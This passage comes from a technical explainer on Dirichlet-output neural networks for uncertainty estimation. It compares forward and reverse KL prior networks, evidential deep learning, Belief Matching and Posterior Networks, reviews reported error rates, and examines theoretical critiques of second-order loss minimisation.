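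Even modest label noise causes trouble for forward KL. If 95% of the labels are for the first class and 5% for the second, the best Dirichlet under forward KL is about Dir(1.08, 0.21). Its precision, 1.3, is still lower than the flat target's, and it gives the first class a probability of only 0.84. Reverse KL yields Dir(96, 6), which gives the first class a probability of 0.94.

### Cross-entropy inside the reverse loss

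An appendix to the 2019 paper splits the reverse loss into two parts. Apart from a constant, it equals

s · Σ_c P(c | x) [ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_c)] − h(q)

where h is the differential entropy. For large arguments ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x), so the bracket is roughly −ln(α_c/α₀), the ordinary cross-entropy for class c, plus a small term that shrinks as α_c grows. The reverse loss therefore contains the usual classification loss, multiplied by s. The small term pushes the precision up, the entropy pushes it down, and they balance at s + K. Evidential deep learning's original paper used a loss of the same digamma form, and Malinin reports that without further terms the precision tended to grow until it caused numerical overflow.

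Because the reverse loss already contains cross-entropy, it needs no auxiliary loss to classify well, unlike the forward loss.

Reverse KL also behaves predictably where familiar and OOD training inputs overlap. If familiar inputs with target Dir(101, 1) and OOD inputs with target Dir(1, 1) are equally common at some point, and their losses have equal weight, the averaged target is Dir(51, 1). If the OOD loss has ten times the weight, the averaged target is about Dir(10, 1). The weight therefore controls how far the region of flat predictions extends into the familiar region.

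Malinin's *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the reverse loss to regression, where the network predicts a distribution over the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. It notes that forward KL would misestimate the data uncertainty there as well. It also notes that the reverse loss has the same form as the objective of variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayes' rule, with one term that measures the fit to the label and another that penalizes divergence from a prior.

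### Overlapping clusters again

Malinin and Gales reused their three overlapping Gaussian clusters to compare the two losses. They surrounded the data with a thin shell of OOD training points, used s = 100 and gave the two tasks equal weight.

The network they trained with forward KL estimated the same data uncertainty everywhere inside the data region, although the classes overlap far more in some places than in others. Its total uncertainty was as high along the class boundaries as outside the data region, so its mutual information was higher along the boundaries than outside, as expected from the 50/50 example. The network they trained with reverse KL estimated the highest data uncertainty where the classes overlap, and its mutual information was low inside the data region and high outside it.

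Malinin's thesis repeats the comparison with well-separated clusters, where the mixture should rarely matter. Both losses captured the total uncertainty, but forward KL still failed at the few points where classes meet. It assigned lower data uncertainty to the point where all three classes meet than to points where only two do. Malinin used s = 1000 and had to weight the OOD loss ten times as heavily as the in-distribution loss for reverse KL to work, so reverse KL needs some tuning.

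Under both losses, differential entropy was low inside the data region and high outside it. Under reverse KL, it also rose where classes overlapped, and Malinin and Gales suggest that in that case it measures total uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity alone. Malinin cautions that the two losses may behave differently on real datasets.

### Error rates on image datasets

Malinin and Gales then trained both kinds of prior network on five image datasets without any auxiliary loss. These are the classification errors in percent, averaged over five training runs except for the ensemble, which combines the five plain networks:

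| Dataset | Classes | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4 | none reported | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.7 | none reported | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Forward KL nearly doubles the error on CIFAR-10, from 8.0% to 14.7%, while reverse KL lowers it to 7.5%. The 2018 network, trained with cross-entropy added to forward KL, reached 8.5%, so the auxiliary loss had offset most of the increase. Malinin and Gales list training settings for forward-KL networks on the two datasets with many classes but give no results for them, saying only that the original loss is hard to train on complex datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg credit the reverse loss with better uncertainty estimates and robustness to attacks,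 but its lower error is the more basic reason to prefer it.

The mixture argument does not fully explain the error rates. Malinin and Gales described CIFAR-10 in 2018 as a dataset with distinct classes and little data uncertainty, so the mixture should have a single dominant peak for most images. Moreover, even at the optimum of forward KL, the class with the most labels gets the largest parameter. A network that fitted the loss perfectly would still predict that class, so the extra errors must come from imperfect fitting. One likely reason is that forward KL pulls the class probabilities together, as in the drop from 0.95 to 0.84 above, so a smaller fitting error can change the predicted class. The cross-entropy term in the reverse KL loss probably also accounts for part of its advantage.

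The small lead of reverse KL over plain networks is less certain. On CIFAR-10, the difference is within the spread across runs. On CIFAR-100, the prior networks also trained on TinyImageNet images as OOD data, which can act as a regulariser. But the networks tested on TinyImageNet trained without OOD data, so extra images cannot explain the gain there.

*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* independently reran the comparison and also found lower error with reverse KL than with forward KL, but it did not reproduce the lead over plain networks. On CIFAR-10 the errors were 11.7% with forward KL, 9.4% with reverse KL and 5.9% for a plain network. The comparison with the plain network is uneven because that network was trained with stochastic gradient descent, while the prior networks could not be trained that way and needed Adam. On CIFAR-100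 and TinyImageNet, where all the networks used Adam, reverse KL was still one to two percentage points worse than the plain network.

### Where the corrected loss still flattens

The same paper's objection to reverse KL is that it divides the target's precision among the overlapping classes, so the output is flatter for an ambiguous input than for a clear one. The effect is tiny with two classes, where mutual information is 0.004 for a clear input, Dir(101, 1), and 0.005 for an ambiguous one, Dir(51, 51), compared with 0.193 for the flat target.

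With many classes, the reverse-KL target for an ambiguous input can have high mutual information. If an input is equally likely to belong to any of 100 classes and s is 100, the target is a Dirichlet with every parameter equal to 2, and its mutual information is 0.23. The flat target's is 0.42, so mutual information separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones less clearly. Few images are ambiguous among 100 classes, but a similar tendency appeared in the rerun on CIFAR-10. Mutual information from the reverse-KL network separated misclassified images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 88.7%, so the network tended to give flatter outputs to familiar images that it got wrong.

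The paper's remedy is to train the network to output Dirichlet parameters below 1 for OOD inputs, which concentrates the density at the corners of the simplex. Setting the OOD parameters in the reverse-KL target to 0.1 did not reliably produce this shape, so the paper replaces the KL loss with cross-entropy and a separate term that controls the precision.

### When forward KL is the right choice

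Malinin and Gales stress that their argument applies to training from labels. The corner-peaked mixture arises because the designer turns each label into a separate Dirichlet. If the training data contained the correct Dirichlet for every input, or class distributions sampled from it, there would be no conflicting targets to average, and forward KL would be a sensible loss. With samples, minimising forward KL amounts to maximum likelihood, which chooses the Dirichlet under which the observed class distributions are most probable. An ensemble's predictions can serve as these samples.

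## The evidence view: Dirichlet networks without out-of-distribution data

The evidence view applies the loaded-die form of Bayes' rule to each input. The network outputs a number of imagined observations for each class, called evidence, and adds them to a fixed prior. If the evidence is zero for every class, the resulting Dirichlet is the prior, which is usually flat. Unlike a prior network, this approach needs no OOD training data, provided that the evidence vanishes on unfamiliar inputs.

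The best-known methods of this type are evidential deep learning, Belief Matching and Posterior Networks. They differ in where the evidence comes from and how the loss limits it.

### Two meanings of "prior" and "posterior"

All three methods can be written as

αₖ(x) = βₖ + eₖ(x)

where β is the fixed prior, usually 1 for every class, and eₖ(x) is the evidence, or pseudo-count, for class k. The idea is still in use. In *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026), a chain of modules adds one evidence vector after another to a running Dirichlet. The evidence is always positive, so the Dirichlet's precision grows at every step for any input, familiar or not.

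The words "prior" and "posterior" are confusing in this literature because both fit the Dirichlet that the network outputs. It is a prior for the label of the current input, hence the name "prior networks", and a posterior with respect to the training data, since the network produces it after learning from them. In the evidence view, "prior" means the fixed Dir(1, …, 1) that all inputs share, and the network's output is the posterior. Ulmer and colleagues use both terms for evidential deep learning in the same survey, calling it a prior network in one part and listing it among the posterior networks in another.

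The evidence methods and prior networks trained with the reverse loss both use a KL divergence with the network's output as the first argument, but the second argument differs. A prior network minimises KL(output ‖ target), where the target depends on the label and on whether the input is in-distribution. The evidence methods use KL(output ‖ prior), where the prior is the same for every input, so they need a separate term to fit the label.

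### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, start from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. This theory lets a reasoner assign belief to a set of possible answers as well as to single answers, and belief in the whole set amounts to "I do not know". Subjective logic, a formal system built on the theory, connects such beliefs to a Dirichlet. With K classes and S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), the belief in class k and the remaining uncertainty are

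bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S

and together they add up to one. Suppose a classifier with ten classes has a belief of 0.8 in the first class and none in the others. Then u is 0.2, S is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 · 50 = 40. The corresponding Dirichlet is Dir(41, 1, …, 1). Later papers call u the vacuity. It depends only on the total evidence, so 40 pseudo-observations spread evenly over the ten classes also give a vacuity of 0.2.

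The network is a standard classifier with the softmax replaced by a ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and keeps the rest as evidence. Each Dirichlet parameter is the evidence for its class plus 1, so it never falls below 1. This prevents the network from predicting Dirichlets with peaks at several corners of the simplex, which the forward KL loss produces.

Sensoy and colleagues consider three losses for fitting a label y:

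- the cross-entropy of the mean prediction, ln S − ln α_y
- the expected cross-entropy over class distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)
- the expected squared error, Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)], where p̂ₖ = αₖ/S and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise

They chose the squared error because the other two losses gave excessively high beliefs and less stable training. This loss consists of a prediction error and the variance of the Dirichlet. They prove that the prediction error is always larger than the variance, so fitting the label takes priority over reducing the variance.

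The fit term alone does not keep evidence for wrong classes down. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A 6 can contain the same circle, but if there are few such sixes, reducing the evidence may cost more on the zeros than it gains on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty:

λₜ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ), with λₜ = min(1, t/10)

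Here t is the training epoch, and α̃ is α with the labelled class's parameter reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight grows over the first ten epochs so that the network does not settle on the flat Dirichlet for images it could still learn to classify. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) calls this penalty a forward KL, while Malinin and Gales call this direction the reverse KL.

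A two-class example shows what the complete loss does. Take an input whose labels are split evenly between the classes, and an output Dir(a, a). These are the average losses for three values of a:

| Output | Expected squared error | Penalty (λ = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Dir(1.12, 1.12) | 0.654 | 0.006 | 0.661 |
| Dir(51, 51) | 0.505 | 2.951 | 3.456 |

The minimum is at about Dir(1.12, 1.12), which is nearly flat, with mutual information of 0.177 nats against 0.193 for the flat Dirichlet. For either label, the penalty counts evidence for the other class as misleading, so it removes nearly all the evidence for both. With a tenth of the penalty weight, the minimum moves only to about Dir(2.8, 2.8). If every label is for the first class, the penalty does not apply to the evidence for that class, and the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows without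 limit.

At its optimum, this loss therefore gives an ambiguous input almost the same output as an unfamiliar one. This follows from the aim of Sensoy and colleagues, who want the total evidence to shrink to zero for a sample that the network cannot classify correctly. But it gives up the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, which prior networks were designed to make.

Their experiments don't test for this problem. They trained a small evidential convolutional network on MNIST and showed it notMNIST, a set of images of letters. The entropy of its class probabilities came closer to the maximum than that of a plain network, dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, about the same as the plain network's 99.4%. When they rotated a handwritten 1, the plain network confidently called it a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty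 rose sharply after about 50 degrees. But the entropy curves cover only the letters, so they don't show how uncertain the network was about ordinary digits, and none of the tests includes digits that are ambiguous but familiar.

### The uncertain cross-entropy and Belief Matching

The expected cross-entropy that Sensoy and colleagues set aside became the standard fit term in later work. It usually goes by the name uncertain cross-entropy, which Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann gave it in 2019 in a paper on predicting events in time:

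UCE = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y)

Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the expected cross-entropy under a Dirichlet depends on the precision as well as the mean. For an input whose labels are split evenly between two classes, it is 1.000 for Dir(1, 1), 0.833 for Dir(2, 2) and 0.698 for Dir(51, 51), while the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.693 in all three cases. The loss falls as precision rises even when the labels disagree, which explains the runaway precision that Malinin reported and why the loss needs an added term to limit precision.

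Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, obtain the counterweight from Bayes' rule. Their method, Belief Matching, treats the class probabilities at an input x as unknown, with the prior Dir(β). If c(x) counts the labels that the training set contains for exactly this input, the posterior is Dir(β + c(x)). The network exponentiates its logits, αₖ = exp(zₖ), and training pushes Dir(α) towards the posterior. It does this by minimising the negative evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference:

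L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) + KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β) )

The KL divergence here covers the whole output, including the evidence for the labelled class, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite amount of evidence even for a clear input.

Nearly every image occurs only once, so c(x) is a single label. With a flat prior and ten classes, the exact posterior is Dir(2, 1, …, 1), which gives the labelled class a probability of only 2/11, or 18%. Joo and colleagues point out that a prior with much smaller parameters would fix this, but the digamma terms then have enormous gradients. They instead keep the flat prior and multiply the KL term by a small factor λ. The minimum becomes

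αₖ = 1 + yₖ/λ

With λ = 0.01 this is Dir(101, 1, …, 1), which gives the labelled class a probability of 92%. In a two-class problem, an input with evenly split labels gives Dir(51, 51). These are the targets of a reverse-KL prior network with s = 100, so 1/λ has the same role as the precision that Malinin and Gales set by hand.

Joo and colleagues justify the factor by noting that multiplying the trained parameters by λ gives λ + yₖ, the exact posterior for one observation and a prior of λ per class. Both versions have the same mean, but their spreads differ. For ten classes, Dir(101, 1, …, 1) has a precision of 110, while Dir(1.01, 0.01, …, 0.01) has a precision of 1.1. Bayes' rule therefore supports the network's class probabilities, but the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which version an engineer uses.

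The results are strongest for accuracy and calibration. With a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, Belief Matching lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 26.4% to 24.2%. On ImageNet, with a larger network, it lowered the error from 20.7% to 20.2% in a single run. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 13.5% to 4.3% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of five networks reached 3.5% with five times the computation. Part of the accuracy gain comes from averaging over class distributions rather than from the prior, since the ResNet-50's error fell from 25.0% to 24.7% without the KL term and to 23.9% with it.

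To test Belief Matching on unfamiliar inputs, Joo and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and plotted the entropy of their predictions for SVHN house numbers. The entropies had a clear peak at high values with Belief Matching but were spread out with the plain network. This entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so the result is evidence of better class probabilities and doesn't test whether the second-order distribution is useful.

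### Posterior Networks: a limited supply of evidence

Neither method constrains the network's output away from its training data, because the loss applies only at the training inputs. A logit that rises as an input moves away from the data can keep rising, and the exponential turns it into a huge pseudo-count. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) point out that nothing prevents the sum of the pseudo-counts over all possible inputs from far exceeding the number of training examples. They also object on principle to prior networks' use of OOD data, because the set of things that are not the training data is infinite and no sample can characterise it.

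Their method computes the evidence from a probability density:

1. An encoder network maps the input x to a short vector z, its position in a latent space.
2. For each class c, a normalising flow gives the density p(z | c) at that position. A normalising flow is a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a more complicated one while keeping track of its density.
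3. The evidence is that density times N_c, the number of training examples in the class, so α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c).

A density must integrate to one, so the evidence for class c integrates to exactly N_c over the latent space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. If training raises the density where the examples lie, the density has to fall elsewhere. Suppose a class has 5,000 training images and its density is a standard Gaussian in one dimension. The pseudo-count is 1,995 at the centre, 22 at three standard deviations and 0.007 at five. At five standard deviations the Dirichlet is practically flat, even though the network was not trained on any examples from there.

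The loss is the uncertain cross-entropy minus the entropy of the Dirichlet:

L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λ · h(Dir(α)), with λ = 10⁻⁵

This loss is Belief Matching's with a flat prior and a different weight, because the entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet. If the network could output any parameters, the loss would be lowest when the labelled class's parameter was 100,001. In a Posterior Network, the density is the main limit on this parameter.

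The budget has two weaknesses. First, it applies only in the latent space, so the encoder can map an unfamiliar image to a point where the training data are dense, and the image then receives plenty of evidence. Charpentier and colleagues derive that the method behaves well for a fixed encoder and a latent point of low density, which leaves open whether unfamiliar images land at such points. Second, density depends on scale because it is an amount per unit of volume. Halving a six-dimensional latent space in every direction multiplies every density by 64, and the encoder can do this during training. The pseudo-counts are therefore not literal counts of similar images. The successor method, the Natural Posterior Network, adjusts the budget to the number of latent dimensions.

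Charpentier and colleagues trained the prior networks with uniform noise as the OOD data, because in practice nobody would have the real OOD test data. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with the VGG16 architecture. Detection is the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent, using each method's epistemic score. The last column uses SVHN images with pixel values from 0 to 255, although the networks had trained on values from 0 to 1.

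| Method | Accuracy | Detecting SVHN | Detecting unscaled SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Prior network, forward KL | 27.5 | 43.2 | 19.1 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 64.8 | 49.4 | 24.8 |
| Posterior Network | 84.9 | 77.7 | 99.3 |

The last column is the best evidence for the density. The unscaled images lie far outside the range of the training data, and both prior networks tended to be more confident on them than on real CIFAR-10 images, while the Posterior Network detected almost all of them. The comparison on ordinary SVHN images is less fair. The reverse-KL network had a 35% error, while Malinin and Gales reported 7.5% on the same dataset, so the baseline was poorly trained and also lacked useful OOD data.

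In another test on MNIST, a prior network trained with real clothing images (FashionMNIST) as OOD data scored 100% at detecting other clothing images, against 97% for the Posterior Network. On handwritten Japanese characters, which the prior network had not trained on, it scored 78% against the Posterior Network's 95%. This supports the complaint that a prior network mainly learns to detect the kind of OOD data used in its training.

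Charpentier and colleagues also removed the flow and let the network output the parameters directly. On a tabular dataset of motor faults, OOD detection fell from 89% to 31%. But accuracy also fell, from 98% to 55%, so we cannot attribute the drop in detection to the missing density alone.

### Training samples with no evidence

The central idea of evidential deep learning causes a problem in training. Pandey and Yu prove that if an evidential network outputs zero evidence for a training sample, the gradient of the loss for that sample is zero. The network therefore learns nothing from the label, even though labels should help most on samples for which the network has no evidence.

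This happens because, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a logit is the gradient with respect to the evidence times the slope of the function that turns logits into evidence. ReLU has a slope of exactly zero for negative logits. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the exponential have slopes that approach zero as the evidence does. With ten classes, an exponential function, logits of −5 for every class and the loss ln S − ln α_y, the gradient for the labelled class's logit is about −0.006. A softmax classifier with the same logits has a gradient of −0.9, roughly 150 times larger.

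Pandey and Yu trained an evidential network with ReLU on just four MNIST digits. It learned two of them, mapped the other two to zero evidence within a few iterations and stayed at 50% accuracy, while a softmax network reached 100%. On CIFAR-100, the choice of function and fit term made a large difference to test accuracy, in percent:

| Fit term | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
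| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 |
| Uncertain cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Cross-entropy of the mean | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 |

The squared error loss, which Sensoy and colleagues preferred on small datasets, performs by far the worst with 100 classes. Pandey and Yu attribute this to the loss being bounded, since it never exceeds 2 however wrong the prediction is. The penalty on wrong evidence worsens the results because it can only push samples towards zero evidence. With ReLU and the penalty at full weight, all 50,000 training images ended up with an average evidence per class of at most 0.01.

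Belief Matching largely avoids the problem because its parameters are exp(zₖ) instead of exp(zₖ) + 1. The flat Dirichlet therefore corresponds to logits of zero, where the exponential has a slope of 1. For ten classes, the loss gradient for the labelled class at that point is −1.54. Posterior Networks can run into a similar difficulty, since an input that the encoder maps to a region of almost no density has almost no evidence. When Charpentier and colleagues fitted the flows to an already trained encoder, accuracy was 98% with batch normalisation, which rescales the encoder's outputs, and 15% without it.

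Pandey and Yu's repair adds a term that rewards evidence for the labelled class:

L_cor = −u · ln(α_y − 1)

The vacuity u is a weight that training treats as a constant. With the exponential function, the gradient of this term is exactly −u, so it is strongest for samples with no evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, extend the fix to other functions by applying the term to the logit itself, as −u · z_y, whenever that logit is negative. They also propose a function that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, to keep the evidence from exploding.

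On ordinary datasets, most of the benefit comes from dropping ReLU. In the 2025 experiments, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 55.5% with ReLU, 75.8% with the exponential, and 76.0% with the exponential and the added term. The 0.2-point gain from the term is well within the variation between runs. The term matters much more when labels are scarce. When Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained image model to CIFAR-100 using five images per class, accuracy rose from 49% to 77%, and the AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-100 rose from 63% to 88%.

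The repair does not make the evidence a reliable measure of confidence. With the penalty at full weight on CIFAR-100, the unrepaired network was 34% accurate, with a calibration error of only 1.6%, because it gave nearly uniform probabilities to many images and was usually wrong about them. The repaired network was about 70% accurate, but its calibration error was 26% because it gave its predictions far too little probability. Pandey and colleagues leave this underconfidence to future work.

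## The critics: labels cannot teach a network how much it does not know

In both prior networks and the evidence methods, the designer sets the sharpness of the Dirichlet through s or the regularisation weight λ. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a loss on labels cannot remove the need for this choice, because labels do not show how uncertain a network should be.

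### Why a second-order distribution has no ground truth

An ordinary classifier learns class probabilities even though each training label gives only a class. This is possible because its loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the average loss over labels drawn from the true class distribution is lowest when the prediction equals that distribution. The rule is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher average loss. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, written as a one for the correct class and zeros for the others.

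To learn a Dirichlet in the same way, a statistician would need a sample of class distributions drawn from it. Bengs and colleagues point out that such data cannot exist, even in principle. The true class distribution at an input is one fixed vector, so anyone who could observe it repeatedly would see the same vector every time. The only second-order distribution the data source could supply at that input is a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single point of the simplex and expresses no uncertainty.

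The spread that a Dirichlet network should output describes the learner's knowledge, which depends on the training set and the learner's assumptions. For example, a more flexible family of models has more epistemic uncertainty on the same data. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning this spread requires a Bayesian approach, in which a prior influences the resulting uncertainty, and cannot rely on observed frequencies alone.

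Every Bayesian posterior depends on its prior, so this dependence is not a flaw in itself. In ordinary Bayesian inference, however, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Critics of Dirichlet networks argue that it does not fade under the losses used to train them.

### Two requirements for a second-order loss

Bengs and colleagues test the losses on a very simple problem, estimating a coin's unknown probability of heads. There are no inputs, and every toss is a label that gives evidence about that probability. Image classification is harder because most images occur only once, so a loss that fails on the coin is unlikely to work there.

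Let Q be a second-order distribution, L₂(Q, y) the loss for predicting Q when the label is y, and Q_N the distribution that minimises the total loss over N tosses. Bengs and colleagues call the loss appropriate if it meets two requirements:

1. **Shrinking.** The expected uncertainty of Q_N never rises as N grows, and at some point it falls.
2. **Convergence.** As N goes to infinity, Q_N converges to a point mass at the true class distribution.

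Both requirements are weak, because they require only that uncertainty move in the right direction and eventually vanish, without specifying how large it should be after, say, ten tosses. A measure of uncertainty qualifies here if it is largest for the uniform distribution and smallest for point masses.

### The coin toss without a penalty

The fit terms of the evidence methods average an ordinary loss over class distributions drawn from the prediction:

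L₂(Q, y) = E_{π∼Q}[ L₁(π, y) ]

With cross-entropy as L₁ this is the uncertain cross-entropy, and with the Brier score it is the expected squared error of evidential deep learning. Both choices of L₁ are convex in π, so Jensen's inequality applies. It states that the loss of the average prediction is never larger than the average loss:

L₁(E_{π∼Q}[π], y) ≤ E_{π∼Q}[ L₁(π, y) ]

Replacing a spread-out Q with a point mass at its mean therefore never raises the loss, and it always lowers these two losses. Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times in 10. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives Dir(8, 4), whose average uncertain cross-entropy over the ten tosses is 0.655. The sharper Dir(70, 30) has a loss of 0.616, and a point mass at 0.7 has the lowest possible loss, 0.611. The same point mass minimises the loss after 7 million heads in 10 million tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the minimiser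 is a point mass at a probability of 1, which means certainty that the coin can never land tails.

Bengs and colleagues observe the same effect one level down, in ordinary probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we score the forecast by drawing a guess from it and counting errors. The honest forecast of 70% heads gives an error rate of 42%, while a forecast of 100% heads gives 30%. Averaging the score over random guesses rewards overconfidence at both levels.

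### The coin toss with a penalty

The evidence methods counter this with a KL penalty. Bengs and colleagues first make the best case for it, using a 2016 result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker. For one observation, the distribution that minimises

E_{π∼Q}[ L₁(π, y) ] + KL(Q ‖ Q₀)

is exactly the Bayesian posterior for the prior Q₀, provided that L₁ is cross-entropy. The penalty also has a natural reading as the price of concentrating Q, so a learner should pay it only when it has good reason to expect the truth in a particular region.

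Trouble starts when the designer adds the penalty to every training example and multiplies it by λ, as the evidence methods do. With a flat prior and cross-entropy this is the Belief Matching loss, and for a fraction m of heads its average is lowest at

Dir(1 + m/λ, 1 + (1 − m)/λ)

The formula contains the fraction of heads but not the number of tosses. Ordinary Bayesian inference counts the prior once for the whole dataset, so the data eventually outweigh it. Here each new toss brings another copy of the prior with it, and the balance between the two never changes. These are the minimisers for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time:

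| Tosses | No penalty | Penalty on every toss, λ = 1 | Penalty on every toss, λ = 0.01 | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | point mass at 0.7 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | Dir(71, 31) | Dir(8, 4) |
| 1,000 | point mass at 0.7 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | Dir(71, 31) | Dir(701, 301) |
| 100,000 | point mass at 0.7 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | Dir(71, 31) | Dir(70001, 30001) |

With λ = 0.01, the output is far too confident after ten tosses and far too cautious after 100,000. It roughly agrees with Bayes' rule only near 100 tosses.

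The output also depends on two things unrelated to the amount of data. One is the true probability being predicted. A flat Dirichlet gives an expected cross-entropy of 1 nat for any coin. Moving all the probability to the true value lowers this by 0.94 nats for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, but by only 0.31 nats for a fair coin. Because the fair coin has so little gain to offset the penalty, a flat output for it may mean, in the words of Bengs and colleagues, "knowing the prediction does not matter".

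The reported uncertainty also depends on the choice of L₁. With λ = 0.01, cross-entropy and the Brier score give a fair coin almost the same spread, a standard deviation of about 0.05. For a coin with 5% heads, cross-entropy gives 0.023 and the Brier score 0.040, a difference of a factor of 1.7 for the same state of knowledge.

### The three theorems

Bengs and colleagues turn this analysis into three theorems. None of the theorems assumes that Q is a Dirichlet distribution, so a richer family would not help.

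1. **No penalty.** If L₁ satisfies Jensen's inequality, the minimiser is a point mass at every sample size. Its uncertainty never falls, because it is already at its minimum, so the shrinking requirement fails.
2. **λ too large.** Here L₁ has to be strictly proper, and near the true class distribution its expected value may rise no faster than a constant times the distance. Above a certain λ, the minimiser converges to something other than a point mass, so the convergence requirement fails.
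3. **λ too small.** Here averaging L₁ over any spread-out Q must cost at least some positive amount ε_Q more than the loss at its mean. If λ is no larger than the smallest ratio of ε_Q to the entropy of Q, the minimiser is again a point mass at every sample size, and the shrinking requirement fails.

The last two theorems together suggest that any λ is either too large or too small. Bengs and colleagues concede that the ranges of λ covered by the two theorems need not meet, so neither theorem might apply to values in between, though they expect sharper bounds to narrow the gap.

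### An error in two of the proofs

The proofs of the second and third theorems compare a spread-out distribution with a point mass, whose entropy they set to zero. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* points out that this is wrong. The entropy here is differential entropy, which is ln w for a uniform density on an interval of width w. It is −4.6 for a width of 0.01 and falls without limit as the interval narrows, so a point mass has an entropy of minus infinity. Since the loss contains −λ times the entropy, the point mass has infinite penalised loss for any positive λ and can never be the minimiser.

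The third theorem fails because its condition on λ cannot be met. Over two classes, the flat Dirichlet has a differential entropy of zero and every other distribution has less, so the ratio of ε_Q to entropy is never positive. Replacing the simplex with a finite grid, on which a point mass has zero entropy, does not help. Moving a tiny amount of probability δ to another grid point raises the loss in proportion to δ but raises the entropy by about δ ln(1/δ), which is relatively much larger. The smallest ratio is then zero, so the theorem covers only the case without a penalty.

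The first theorem does not involve entropy and still holds. The second theorem's proof is faulty, but its conclusion is true and holds more widely than Bengs and colleagues stated. The coin formula shows that the minimiser keeps a fixed spread in the limit for every positive λ, so no constant λ between "too large" and "too small" would work. The *Mirage* paper derives the fixed spread from a general theorem about the fixed target that such losses impose on a network.

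The requirement that uncertainty shrink with more data can also fail for positive λ, though for a different reason than the third theorem gives. For a fair coin and λ = 0.01, the minimiser after one toss is Dir(101, 1) or Dir(1, 101), with a differential entropy of −3.63. After very many tosses it is close to Dir(51, 51), whose entropy is −1.59. Mutual information also rises slightly, so by both measures the reported uncertainty is higher after a million tosses than after one.

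The correction changes the critics' argument and removes their claim that a small positive λ produces complete certainty, but it leaves them with a stronger result than the one they published.

Bengs and colleagues mention an obvious fix, letting λ decrease as the dataset grows. For the coin, setting λ = 1/N in the formula gives Dir(1 + Nm, 1 + N(1 − m)), which is exactly the Bayesian posterior. They object that the designer then controls the uncertainty from outside. The objection is a strong one in classification, because the right pseudo-count for an image is the number of training examples that are informative about it, which is large for a typical cat and small for an unusual one. Setting λ to 1/50,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would give every familiar image a pseudo-count of 50,000. The density in a Posterior Network is meant to supply a local count, but that count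 comes from the density model, not from the loss.

### What the simulation measured

Bengs and colleagues also computed the minimisers numerically, using the Brier score and letting Q be any mixture of two Dirichlets. They divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins and reported the ordinary Shannon entropy in bits, which is 0 for a point mass and 9.97 for the uniform distribution. These are the averages over ten runs for a fair coin:

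| λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

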